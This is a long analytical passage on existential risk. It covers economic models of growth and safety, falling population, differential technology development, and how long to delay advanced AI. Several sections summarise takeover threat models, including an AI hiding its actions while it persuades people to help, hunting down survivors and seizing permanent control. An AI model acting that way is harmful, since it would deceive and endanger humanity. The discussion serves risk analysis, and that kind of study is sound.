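Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad asks for details and tries to supply some, such as the world uniting politically. Replacing a government that represents 5 per cent of the world's people with one that represents everyone would multiply the population the government cares about by 20, or by only about six in the case of China or India. Thorstad thinks even 20 is far too little. He seems to miss the main benefit of unity, which is that there would be no rival powers to fight a nuclear war, however much or little the world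 government cared about the future. But he is right that nobody has explained how such unity would come about, and a bad world government could itself be an existential catastrophe.

Settling other planets is the second hope. It would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but these are a tiny part of the total risk, and Thorstad doubts that a Martian colony would be safe from a hostile AI or a designed plague. Without advanced AI, only the second of these threats applies, and a journey of several months would be a fairly good quarantine. The larger difficulty is that the colony would have to survive without supplies from Earth, and it could take centuries to reach that point.

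Thorstad considers the third reason, that richer societies will pay for safety, the strongest. He leaves out a fourth, that advanced AI might manage all the other dangers. This couldn't happen in a world that never builds advanced AI, so his scepticism applies more strongly there than in our world.

But his argument does not show that the risk will stay high. Human-made existential risk was close to zero for nearly all of history, so today's high level is already a break with the past, and it would be odd to assume that the future must match it. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that the hypothesis does not have to be probable, because a small chance of a very long future is enough to make the stakes high. Thorstad quotes him in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*.

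The reply only partly works for the number of years humanity has. Suppose someone gives a 90 per cent chance to Ord's rate lasting for ever, and a 10 per cent chance to a short time of perils, with two centuries at Ord's rate and 0.1 per cent a century after that. Compared with certainty that Ord's rate lasts for ever, the median survival time rises only from 760 years to about 850, but the chance of lasting 10,000 years rises from about 1 in 9,000 to nearly 8 per cent.

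### Faster progress and standing still

Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that the hypothesis has had surprisingly little defence, and try to supply one. In the simplest model of *Existential Risk and Growth*, in the version of December 2024, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Each level has its own yearly risk, δ(A), which reflects dangers such as the ability to engineer pathogens and protections such as vaccines. Technology only moves forward, so humanity passes through each level once. The cumulative hazard is

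X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

where Ȧ is the speed of progress, so that 1/Ȧ is the time spent at each level. The chance of never suffering a human-made catastrophe is e^(−X).

Suppose humanity has to pass through a range of technology levels at which the existential risk is 0.2 per cent a year. At the present speed of progress this takes 150 years, and humanity has a 74 per cent chance of surviving it. At twice the speed it takes 75 years, and the chance is 86 per cent. Faster progress would bring humanity to the riskiest levels sooner, so people living through it might think it was making the world more dangerous, but it would also take humanity past those levels sooner.

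If more advanced technology never becomes safe enough, X is infinite, and a catastrophe is certain at any speed that leaves X infinite. In this model, moving faster along the path cannot reduce the chance of surviving for good, whether X is finite or infinite.

Permanent stagnation would keep the yearly risk at its current level, making long-term survival impossible. Going backwards would not help either. If some disaster set the world back to 1924, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write, people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the past century again.

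"Impossible" here means impossible over an infinite future. If technology stopped advancing when the risk was 1 in 100,000 a year, humanity's median survival time would be 69,000 years, which most people would not call doom. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case in which faster growth shortens humanity's life expectancy, because stopping at a low level of technology would have kept the risk tiny. The model also assumes that a world with fixed technology cannot make itself safer. But people could spend decades fitting air filters and dismantling warheads without inventing anything, which would lower the yearly risk, though not to zero.

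### Whether richer societies would buy safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main argument for why the risk should fall is that safety is a luxury, which people buy more of as they grow richer. Aschenbrenner writes in *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, that people will now give up far more to prevent a death than people a century ago would, because they are richer. Economists have proposed a similar pattern for pollution, called a Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once the country can afford to clean up.

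In the model, technology sets how much people could consume, and a planner decides what share of it, x, they actually consume. The rest goes on safety, or on forgoing dangerous products. The yearly risk is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

where δ̄, α and β are constants. In the paper's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the risk doubles. If they keep their old standard of living and give up the whole gain for safety, x halves and the risk halves too.

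Whether the planner gives up enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people who already have plenty. If γ is above 1, the planner eventually cuts risk fast enough for humanity to have some chance of surviving indefinitely. If it is 1 or less, a catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which is in line with the estimates they cite.

Their simulation begins in 1949 and sets the present risk at about 0.1 per cent a year. The risk rises for roughly another 25 years, while the planner spends nothing on safety, and then falls, eventually by about 0.4 per cent of its current level each year. Humanity's chance of surviving for good is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead along this path would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a 20-year halt to all technology at today's risk would lower it by about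 1.3 points.

By a rough calculation from those settings, a growing world accumulates more total risk over about the first three centuries than a world frozen at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, because the growing world's annual risk rises before it falls. In this model, growth therefore gives humanity a better chance of surviving for ever, but the freeze gives it a better chance of reaching 2200.

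Some evidence suggests that societies shift towards safety as they get richer. Clancy lists the rising shares of research devoted to health and of income spent on it, and the sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules. But most health spending protects the people who pay for it, or at least their fellow citizens. Protection from extinction benefits people in every country, so each country would prefer others to pay. Ord estimated that the world spent about 100 million dollars in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a great underestimate, since it leaves out regulation and work done for other reasons.

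Thorstad had criticised an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner alone, in which risk came from consumption. He objected that biological weapons become more dangerous as knowledge grows, whether or not anyone consumes more. In the later model technology raises the risk directly, and its authors think this answers him. Thorstad also objected that real governments are nothing like the model's ideal planner, and that objection still stands. The result is less fanciful than it sounds, because the planner need not care much about distant generations, but the planner must still act for the whole world at once.

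### Where the result fails

The argument for speed weakens when the danger is a transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the years needed to make the same progress, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk for half as long, so the total doubles. When all of the risk is transition risk, stopping progress completely is the safest choice.

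Faster progress helps in more cases when there is a careful planner, but this partly depends on the assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases can do this, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

Policy can also fail to keep up with technology. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. With slow technological progress, the cumulative hazard is 2, which leaves a 14 per cent chance of surviving for good. With faster progress, the hazard is infinite and the chance is zero. This may be the most realistic case in the paper, because treaties take years to negotiate however fast biology advances. If negotiation is what limits safety, slowing biology would help. Aschenbrenner warned in the original paper that even with ideal policy, a catastrophe could be unavoidable if a larger economy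 is much more dangerous and research yields less and less.

In the abstract of the paper's December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner now conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", provided that some risky technology already exists. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the paper, adds that the safest growth rate can be finite if a faster pace makes experiments disproportionately more dangerous, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

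The newsletter concludes that caution should never mean slowing down. That doesn't follow, because the safest rate could be above zero and still lower than today's. The 2024 paper explicitly says that it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways richer societies become safe in its model. A ban on advanced AI would also be narrower than stagnation in the model, which halts everything.

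### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Without advanced AI, though, progress might stall by itself, because research depends on researchers and people are having fewer children. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at a little over 10 billion in the 2080s. If women then had an average of 1.5 children each, about the recent rate in much of Europe, the population would shrink by roughly 1 per cent a year.

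In 2022 the economist Charles Jones worked out how a shrinking population would affect living standards if new ideas come from people. Ideas and incomes can increase without limit if the population grows, but if it shrinks, each generation adds less than the last and the total approaches a ceiling. Incomes would level off at about 7.4 times today's if they now grow by 2 per cent a year, their growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, and that number falls by 1 per cent a year. If ideas also become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, as some evidence suggests, the ceiling could be less than twice today's level.

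If we put these ceilings into Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the risk settles permanently at about 0.13 per cent a year with the higher one and about 0.18 per cent with the lower. Both rates are above the simulation's starting rate of 0.1 per cent today, because progress stops before people are rich enough to buy much safety. The median survival times at those final rates are about 540 and 380 years. Even if growth never stopped, on the simulation's settings technology would eventually have to grow faster than the fifth power of time for humanity to have any chance of surviving for good.

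MacAskill made the same point without equations in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He compares humanity to someone climbing a cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall if they stay still and will be safe only at the top. He fears that progress will stall for a long time at a level where people can make terrible weapons but can't yet defend against them.

The comparison assumes that the cliff has a top and that the climber is already too high to rest. A smaller population would also contain fewer people able to make a pathogen. If the risk from biology is proportional to their number, and that number falls by 1 per cent a year, the total risk over all future years is finite, as in the last row of the first table. This is hardly a solution, since a population shrinking at that rate would fall below 5,000 in about 1,400 years. The decline probably wouldn't continue for ever, because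 groups that have more children would gradually make up more of the population.

The effect of a falling population also depends on the kind of world without advanced AI. In the simple-tools world, only people do research. In the frozen world, existing AI systems already do some of it and could do more as computers become cheaper, so progress might continue for a long time after the population peaks.

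### What a year of science is worth

Clancy asks whether speeding up science is worthwhile if it also brings forward a time when small groups can design dangerous viruses. He begins with a parent who could pause all science for one year. The pause would delay the danger by a year, but a grandchild would miss a year's worth of progress. If d is the extra chance of dying each year once the danger has arrived, and U is the value of a life, the year of science costs 2dU, because the death of the child also prevents the grandchild's life. Clancy estimates that it raises the value of the grandchild's life by 0.125 per cent through higher income and 0.261 per cent through better health. The two sides balance when

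d = (0.125% + 0.261%) / 2 ≈ 0.19%

His preferred, more detailed model gives a break-even d of 0.12 per cent. He uses forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to estimate that the actual d is between 0.002 and 0.04 per cent. This is at most a third of the break-even value, so he finds that the benefits of science outweigh its risks.

That calculation leaves out extinction, and including it reverses the answer for some people. The biosecurity experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, the experts' figures imply that anyone who values humanity's future at more than about 100 years of present welfare should not want faster science. Someone using the superforecasters' figures would have to value the future enormously to reach the same conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but nothing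 in either group's record yet shows whose long-range forecasts are better.

The same forecasts give a hint about the path. Clancy converts them into a yearly chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1 per cent of humanity:

| Period | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2030 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.35% | 0.06% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The experts' figures fit a time of perils that is mostly over by mid-century. Clancy calls this weak evidence, since only 14 biosecurity experts took part and their answers varied widely. It is even weaker evidence about a world without advanced AI, because most participants expected AGI by 2100 and some may have been counting on it to provide the defences that reduce the risk.

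### Changing the order of inventions

Differential technology development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the defence arrives before the threat or soon after it. This is more targeted than speeding up or slowing down all technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well do more good than any change in the overall pace.

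Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year 30 and the defence against it in year 50, with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year in between. The gap adds 2 per cent to the total risk. If all research went 25 per cent faster, the two would arrive in years 24 and 40, and the gap would add 1.6 per cent. If people instead delayed the threat by ten years and brought the defence forward by five, the gap would shrink to five years and add only 0.5 per cent.

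The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could do this for long. In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, he wrote that "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together" that nobody can separate them, and he expected any attempt to break down within about a decade. Clancy replies that several years could be quite valuable if transformative AI is coming soon. If advanced AI is never built, people would have to keep the defences ahead of new threats for as long as those threats kept appearing.

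Von Neumann was surely right about some technologies. Thorstad reports Ord's view that research on deflecting asteroids could do more harm than good, because anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. An asteroid large enough to threaten the species hits Earth only once in many millions of years, so even a very small chance of misuse could add more risk than deflection removes. But it is hard to see how anyone could kill millions of people with air filters or respirators. Von Neumann's argument is therefore a better reason to choose defences with no obvious military use than to give up on changing the order in which technologies are developed.

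### What would have to last

Ord calls the goal existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Reaching it requires getting past the present dangers and then having safeguards that last. In the journal version of his paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad writes that he knows of no proposal that would remove existential risk for all future time. He also asks whether anyone can really imagine institutions founded today still having descendants in millions of years.

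Some safeguards can end sooner. DNA orders need to be screened until other defences can stop a designed pathogen, which may take several decades. Arms control has to last as long as large nuclear arsenals exist, and something must then prevent countries from rebuilding them, because they will still know how. Asteroid surveys have to continue, or at least resume every century or so, while most people live on Earth. A ban on mirror bacteria might have to be permanent unless somebody develops good countermeasures. If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, the world will keep needing new bans.

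The record of institutions is mixed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has existed only since 1957. The oldest European universities have lasted for about 900 years and the papacy for nearly 2,000, but both have done badly in some centuries, and neither had to prevent every attempt at a particular act.

An institution that sometimes fails may still be good enough if people can replace it quickly. Suppose the existential risk is 1 in a million a year while the institution works, but it collapses after 500 years on average, and the risk is then 1 in 1,000 a year until people rebuild it. If rebuilding takes 50 years, the average risk is about 1 in 11,000 a year, nearly all of it from the gaps, and the median survival time is about 7,500 years. If rebuilding takes five years, the median is about 64,000 years. Making the institution last ten times as long would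 give about the same median, but nobody knows how to design one that lasts 5,000 years. People do know how to store instructions, train people in several countries and install equipment in buildings in advance, all of which would shorten a gap or make it less dangerous.

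## Whether other dangers are as urgent as advanced AI

A ban on advanced AI would leave every other danger in place. Some people think concern about AI is misdirected, because nuclear weapons and biotechnology already exist and superintelligence does not. If they are right, a ban would add little to the time humanity has, and the effort spent negotiating one might do more good elsewhere.

### One more actor among thousands

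*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) makes the most detailed case that other dangers are as urgent, extending Sotos's earlier model of biotechnology. It separates the mind that makes decisions from the means by which it acts on the world. A mind with no connection to the outside can't hurt anyone, however clever it is. Stalin was no superintelligence, but he was able to have about a million people killed in 1937 and 1938 because he controlled the security services. People already control several means of ending civilisation, so a superintelligence would only be one more actor able to use them.

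Sotos imagines 3,000 biologists who know how to end civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The formula from his earlier paper gives a median survival time of 231 years. One more actor of the same kind, human or machine, shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and one more actor shortens it by less than seven hours.

Those losses are small because Sotos gives the AI the same one-in-a-million chance as a biologist of ending civilisation each year. He also considers a 5 per cent annual chance, a generous increase on the 2008 Oxford survey, whose respondents gave a 5 per cent chance that superintelligence would kill a billion people by 2100. Such an AI would be as dangerous as about 50,000 of his biologists, and his formula then gives a median of about 13 years instead of 231.

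| Risk from everything except AI | Median without AI, in years | Loss from an AI at 1 in a million a year | Median with an AI at 5 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 people at 1 in a million a year | 3.9 | 11 minutes | 3.0 |
| 30,000 people at 1 in a million a year | 23 | 7 hours | 8.5 |
| 3,000 people at 1 in a million a year | 231 | 28 days | 12.8 |
| Ord's figures, 8.7 per cent a century | 760 | 10 months | 13.3 |
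| Superforecasters' total without AI | 8,700 | 108 years | 13.5 |

AI matters in this model unless its risk is very low or people are so dangerous that civilisation would last only a few years without it. Even at the survey's rate of about 1 in 1,800 a year, AI would cut the 231 years to 195. The top row uses Sotos's count of published geneticists. If that row had been accurate when he wrote in August 2021, civilisation would have had a 39 per cent chance of lasting until now, which is weak evidence that the row overstates the danger.

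Another of his examples shows how much a single actor can matter. In 2021, 2,755 people and families had at least a billion dollars each, which might be enough to pay for the staff and equipment to make a civilisation-ending plague. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so every year, the median time until one of them did would be 251 years. Raising just one person's chance to 15 per cent a year would cut the median to 4.2 years, and the formula would give the same result if that actor were not human.

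Sotos also argues that if people already have a 99 per cent chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, AI can add at most one percentage point to the risk. But the same reasoning would make biotechnology unimportant if AI had the 99 per cent chance. Suppose instead that AI and biotechnology each carry a risk of 5 per cent a year. Together they have an 87 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within 20 years. Removing either one lowers this by 23 points, to 64 per cent, and removing the other as well eliminates the remaining 64. Work on each danger is therefore worth more if somebody also deals with the other. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues more generally that reducing existential risk is less valuable when overall risk is high.

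The ceiling leads Sotos to suggest that progress towards superintelligence could reduce the threat from it, because better software would make biological attacks easier and leave less risk for AI to add. This would lower AI's share of the risk while putting everyone in more danger.

### Existing weapons, independent actors and narrow software

At first, a superintelligence would have only the weapons and machines that already exist. Sotos therefore wants to make those harder to misuse, much as the United States built controls to prevent unauthorised nuclear launches. He also points out that some plans take time however clever the planner is, such as those that need billions of doses of a virus. This is a good argument for safeguards, but a delay helps only if people notice the plan and can still stop it.

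He recognises that a superintelligence might invent new weapons, but thinks it would not need to while existing ones remained unguarded. If safeguards worked, new weapons would matter more. In a footnote, he accepts that the best defence against superintelligence is a civilisation unable to build it, which is close to what supporters of a ban want.

The formula also leaves out AI's effects on other dangers, because it adds AI as one actor to a fixed list and assumes that the actors don't influence one another. Sotos himself counts words as a means of acting on the world, and an AI good at persuasion could make people more dangerous. An AI that anyone could consult would also increase the number of capable people. Righetti estimates an elevenfold rise from AI well short of superintelligence. Such an AI might help defenders too, so the net effect could be more danger or less. *Preparing for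 the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will change the speed and order in which other problems arrive, including problems with nuclear weapons and missile defence.

Sotos thinks narrow software will become dangerous sooner than superintelligence. He calls a program a "savant" if it far exceeds people at one or a few tasks, and thinks savants will help malicious people search the enormous number of possible genomes for a dangerous one. He reasons that software must excel at biotechnology before it can excel at everything, as a superintelligence would, so savants have to come first. That doesn't follow, because a general system could reach that level in many fields at about the same time. OpenAI's o3, which matched the virologists in 2025, was a general-purpose model.

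Specialised tools have also advanced quickly. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that biologists knew the structures of about 50,000 proteins when he wrote *The Precipice*, and that DeepMind's AlphaFold had since produced 200 million. He saw no direct effect on existential risk, but warned that faster progress in biology could leave less time to prepare for new dangers. A ban on advanced AI might not prevent this, because the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow many specialised systems. Software for designing pathogens could therefore keep improving even if no one ever builds advanced AI.

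### AI as a way out of the nuclear age

Another argument is that AI is dangerous, but humanity can't safely go without it for long because of the risk of nuclear war. One advocate of faster AI development calls each year since Hiroshima a miracle. On this view, people could survive most financial, environmental and political crises in themselves, but any of them can start a war that turns nuclear. Trade, education and ties between national elites seemed to be reducing the danger after 1991. But since the mid-2010s, Xi's concentration of power in China and Russia's return to conquest have shown how fragile that progress was.

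The advocate therefore argues that people might accept guidance from a superhuman AI, because it could foresee the results of policies better than any government and would have no national interests of its own. The advocate believes nuclear war will otherwise come sooner or later, and so thinks even a reckless gamble on AI is worth taking.

Cortright (2025), in *Did You Know That the Risk of Nuclear War Is Greater Now*, considers the risk of nuclear war higher than it has been for decades. Ord also thought it had risen, but he knew of no scientific account of how an all-out war with current arsenals could cause human extinction. He expected the arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot.

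The case for gambling on AI assumes that nuclear war would probably end humanity's prospects. If the existential risk from nuclear war is 1 in 10,000 a year, as in the earlier worked example, waiting a decade adds 0.1 percentage points of risk. Even if AI removed the nuclear danger completely, building it a decade sooner would reduce the total risk only if doing so added less than 0.1 percentage points to the risk from AI, and a reckless gamble could easily add more.

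The advocate also assumes that the AI would be impartial, which people who fear AI doubt. If the AI gave the countries that followed it a decisive advantage, as the advocate expects, their rivals might attack before it was finished. Arms-control specialists are instead moving to limit AI's role. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* lists seven principles from a conference, including that people must keep meaningful control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

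The advocate also cites the lack of any sign of other civilisations. An AI that destroyed its makers would survive and could spread through the galaxy, whereas a nuclear war would leave nothing to spread. The lack of signs might therefore mean that nuclear war destroys more civilisations than AI does. But life or intelligence may be so rare that no other civilisation ever arose nearby, in which case the lack of signs is not evidence about either danger.

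The advocate does make one fair demand, that people who want a ban say how else humanity will escape the nuclear danger. Crisis networks, smaller arsenals and resilient food supplies would each reduce the danger, but nobody has a plan that would end it.

### Adding the other risks together

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* provide a third argument. His estimates for risks other than AI combine to 8.7 per cent a century, nearly as much as the 10 per cent he gives AI. If all these rates stayed constant, humanity's median survival time would be about 350 years. Removing the risk from AI would raise this to 760 years, while removing all the other risks instead would raise it to 660. If Ord's figures are right, solving the problem of AI would leave almost half the total risk in place.

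Still, no other single danger is as large as AI. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics, the largest other danger he names, at a third of the risk from AI, and the risk from nuclear war at a hundredth. In 2024, he thought that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. He did not think any of his estimates had moved far.

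The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament provide better support for this argument. Their median forecasts imply a 0.62 per cent risk by 2100 from everything except AI, and a 0.38 per cent risk from AI. However, their worst errors on questions that have since been settled were about AI.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the arguments for AI risk turn out to be weak, other causes, including poverty and global health, become relatively more attractive. That would change priorities but not how long humanity would last without AI. If Ord cut his estimate for AI from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the other dangers would make up about 90 per cent of the total risk, but humanity's median survival time without AI would still be 760 years.

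### Investment and dates

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nuclear war and bioterrorism are real threats. In *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, a page on their book's website, they argue that AI is different because so much money is going into making it more capable. Investors don't spend tens of billions of dollars on superviruses, and private companies aren't competing to build bigger nuclear bombs. They add that AI brings wealth and power until it crosses some unknown threshold and kills everyone. They compare this to imaginary nuclear power plants that become more profitable as their uranium is enriched, until at some unknown level of enrichment they ignite the atmosphere.

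The contrast with biology is less clear than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Governments and companies spend heavily on knowledge and equipment that could be used to make a supervirus, even though nobody invests in superviruses themselves. The US National Institutes of Health alone had a budget of 42 billion dollars in 2020. The difference is that someone has to turn medical research into a weapon, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI companies are building the dangerous thing itself. Investment in AI shows that it is advancing quickly, but a separate argument is needed to show that the result would be lethal.

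Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school. That implies roughly even odds of death within 18 years, or nearly 4 per cent a year. This is close to the rate Sotos used for his most dangerous AI. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 over a century, if spread evenly, gives an annual risk nearly 40 times lower. Much of the disagreement about whether AI deserves priority comes from these different estimates of the risk from AI, and hardly any comes from different views of nuclear war or disease.

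Recent forecasts put advanced AI very near. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

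In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more cautious, putting the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. These forecasts change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster had moved the date for an AI able to replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Relying on any particular year would be unwise, but nobody expects nuclear war or an engineered pandemic to become so much more likely in 2027.

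Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI surpasses experts at nearly everything by the end of 2027, and a 2 per cent chance that its arrival would lead to an existential catastrophe, perhaps some years later. Going without a ban until then adds one percentage point of risk from AI. Ord's other dangers add about 0.1 points over the same 13 months. If the chance of such AI arriving by then were only 5 per cent, the two risks would be equal. Totals for a whole century don't show this difference in timing. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists using cumulative risk instead of risk per period as a common error.

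In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to compare what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. They found that disagreements about existential risk came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of AI. They differ over how fast AI will improve, which will presumably become clear fairly soon, and over whether people could recover from its failures, which nobody can safely test.

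### Killing many people and killing everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, finds pandemics and nuclear war more tangible than AI doom. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes his team's study of whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. They concluded that it probably couldn't do so with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would need another way to reach them. The team also thought a huge secret release of industrial greenhouse gases, far stronger than carbon dioxide, could make the planet uninhabitable.

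To cause human extinction, an AI would need to intend to, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while it hid its actions, and keep running without human support. Vermeer thinks this would be very hard but not impossible.

His findings are more a reason to treat AI separately from the other dangers than to dismiss it. Nuclear wars and viruses can't seek out survivors, so remote islands and sealed shelters offer real protection. An AI with all four abilities could keep pursuing survivors after the first disaster. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on these dangers, replies that such an AI would not need to hurry, because once people had permanently lost control, it could eliminate the remaining communities at any time.

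*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages. A catastrophe has to begin, grow to a global scale and then reach everyone. Prevention can stop it at the first stage, response at the second and resilience at the third. If each defence independently has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. If an intelligent opponent has the same chance of defeating each of the first two, but a 1 in 2 chance of defeating the third because it can hunt for survivors, the overall chance rises to 1 in 200. These invented numbers illustrate why two dangers equally likely to kill a billion people can carry very different risks of extinction.

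AI might also cause an existential catastrophe without killing everyone, by taking permanent control of humanity's future, an outcome Vermeer's team did not count. Survivors of a nuclear war would at least have a chance to rebuild, with no one in control to stop them. But the team also didn't ask whether an AI would ever want to harm people, and someone who thinks this very unlikely can accept this comparison and still worry more about disease.

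### Size, nearness and the value of extra effort

Calling two dangers equally urgent may mean that they are equally large, equally near, or equally worth extra effort. Ord's other risks nearly match AI in size over a century, but not over the next year or two on the forecasts above. Nuclear war is near in the sense that it could happen tomorrow, but that was also true 50 years ago. Neither size nor nearness settles where an extra dollar or researcher would do the most good. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* notes that his figures measure the scale of each risk, not how easily people could reduce it or how much work others are already doing.

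Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, offers a way to compare the value of extra work. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumes that each doubling of the total work on it adds about the same chance of success. The value of a little extra work is then proportional to

p × n / r

where p is the chance of having to face the danger, n is how useful work done today will be when the danger comes, and r is the total amount of work that people will do before then.

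Cotton-Barratt applied this to AI that arrives within 20 years and AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now, using estimates from a few colleagues at Oxford. Their median estimates were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that work on it was 1.5 times as useful, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and 10 gives 3.3, so extra work on early AI was worth about three times as much as extra work on later AI. In a second model, in which work done now attracts more work later, the later case was worth about one and a half times as much as the early one, so a nearer problem has an advantage but is not always the better one to work on.

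By the same formula, extra work on a smaller danger can do more good. On Ord's figures, AI is three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe. But if AI safety received six times as much useful work as pandemic prevention, and work today were equally relevant to both, extra work on pandemics would do twice as much good as extra work on AI. Company spending on making AI more capable doesn't count as safety work, so the investment that worries Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't show that AI safety already gets enough attention.

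Nuclear risk may be neglected in this sense. Ord reports that the MacArthur Foundation provided about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction before it withdrew. If nobody permanently replaced that money, future work would fall to 55 per cent of its previous level, and by this formula an extra dollar would be worth about 1.8 times as much as before. A grant for arms control could then be a good choice even for someone who considers AI much more dangerous.

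Sotos fears that concern about superintelligence will divert resources from biological defence. Some work helps with both, since a respirator protects against a virus whether a person or an AI designed it. Vermeer likewise recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance, whatever the source of the threat. Political attention is harder to share. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, Yudkowsky and Soares urge campaigners not to tie a ban on superintelligence to other causes, because each added demand would drive some supporters away. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals while each still saw the other as a terrible threat. A ban on advanced AI would need similar cooperation between rivals, and their diplomats might have to negotiate it alongside limits on nuclear weapons.

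## How long advanced AI could be delayed before waiting costs more than it saves

A ban on advanced AI would give people time to make it safer, but each year of the ban would expose them to another year of existential risk from other sources. Binder set out a simple model of this trade-off in 2021. In the model, safe AI ends every other existential risk, unsafe AI causes human extinction, and people can build AI whenever they choose. Their only goal is to maximise the chance of a good outcome.

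### When another year stops helping

Let q(t) be the chance that AI built in year t is safe, and S(t) the chance that humanity survives until then. The chance of a good outcome is

W(t) = S(t) × q(t)

With a background hazard of h, S shrinks by a fraction h each year. W keeps rising as long as q grows by a larger fraction than that, so the rule is

wait while q′/q > h

where q′ is the yearly gain in q. As Bostrom summarises it, the best moment to build comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. If AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and another year of research would raise this to 51 per cent, the proportional gain is 2 per cent. The wait is then worthwhile unless the background hazard is above 2 per cent a year.

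Suppose the risk from AI, r = 1 − q, falls by a constant fraction k of itself each year. Then q′ = kr, and people should wait while kr/(1 − r) > h. Solving for r gives the AI risk at which they should stop waiting and build:

r* = h / (h + k)

If k is 10 per cent a year, r* is about 1 per cent when h is 0.1 per cent a year and about 9 per cent when h is 1 per cent. If the risk starts at r₀, the best delay is ln(r₀/r*)/k years. The table applies this formula to two of the earlier estimates of background risk and to a much higher one.

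| Background risk per year | Yearly fall in AI risk | Build when AI risk reaches | Best delay if AI risk starts at 50% | Best delay if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008% (superforecasters' total) | 10% | 0.08% | 64 years | 48 years |
| 0.008% | 2% | 0.4% | 242 years | 161 years |
| 0.09% (Ord) | 10% | 0.9% | 40 years | 24 years |
| 0.09% | 2% | 4.4% | 122 years | 42 years |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 17 years | 1 year |
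| 1% | 2% | 33% | 20 years | none |

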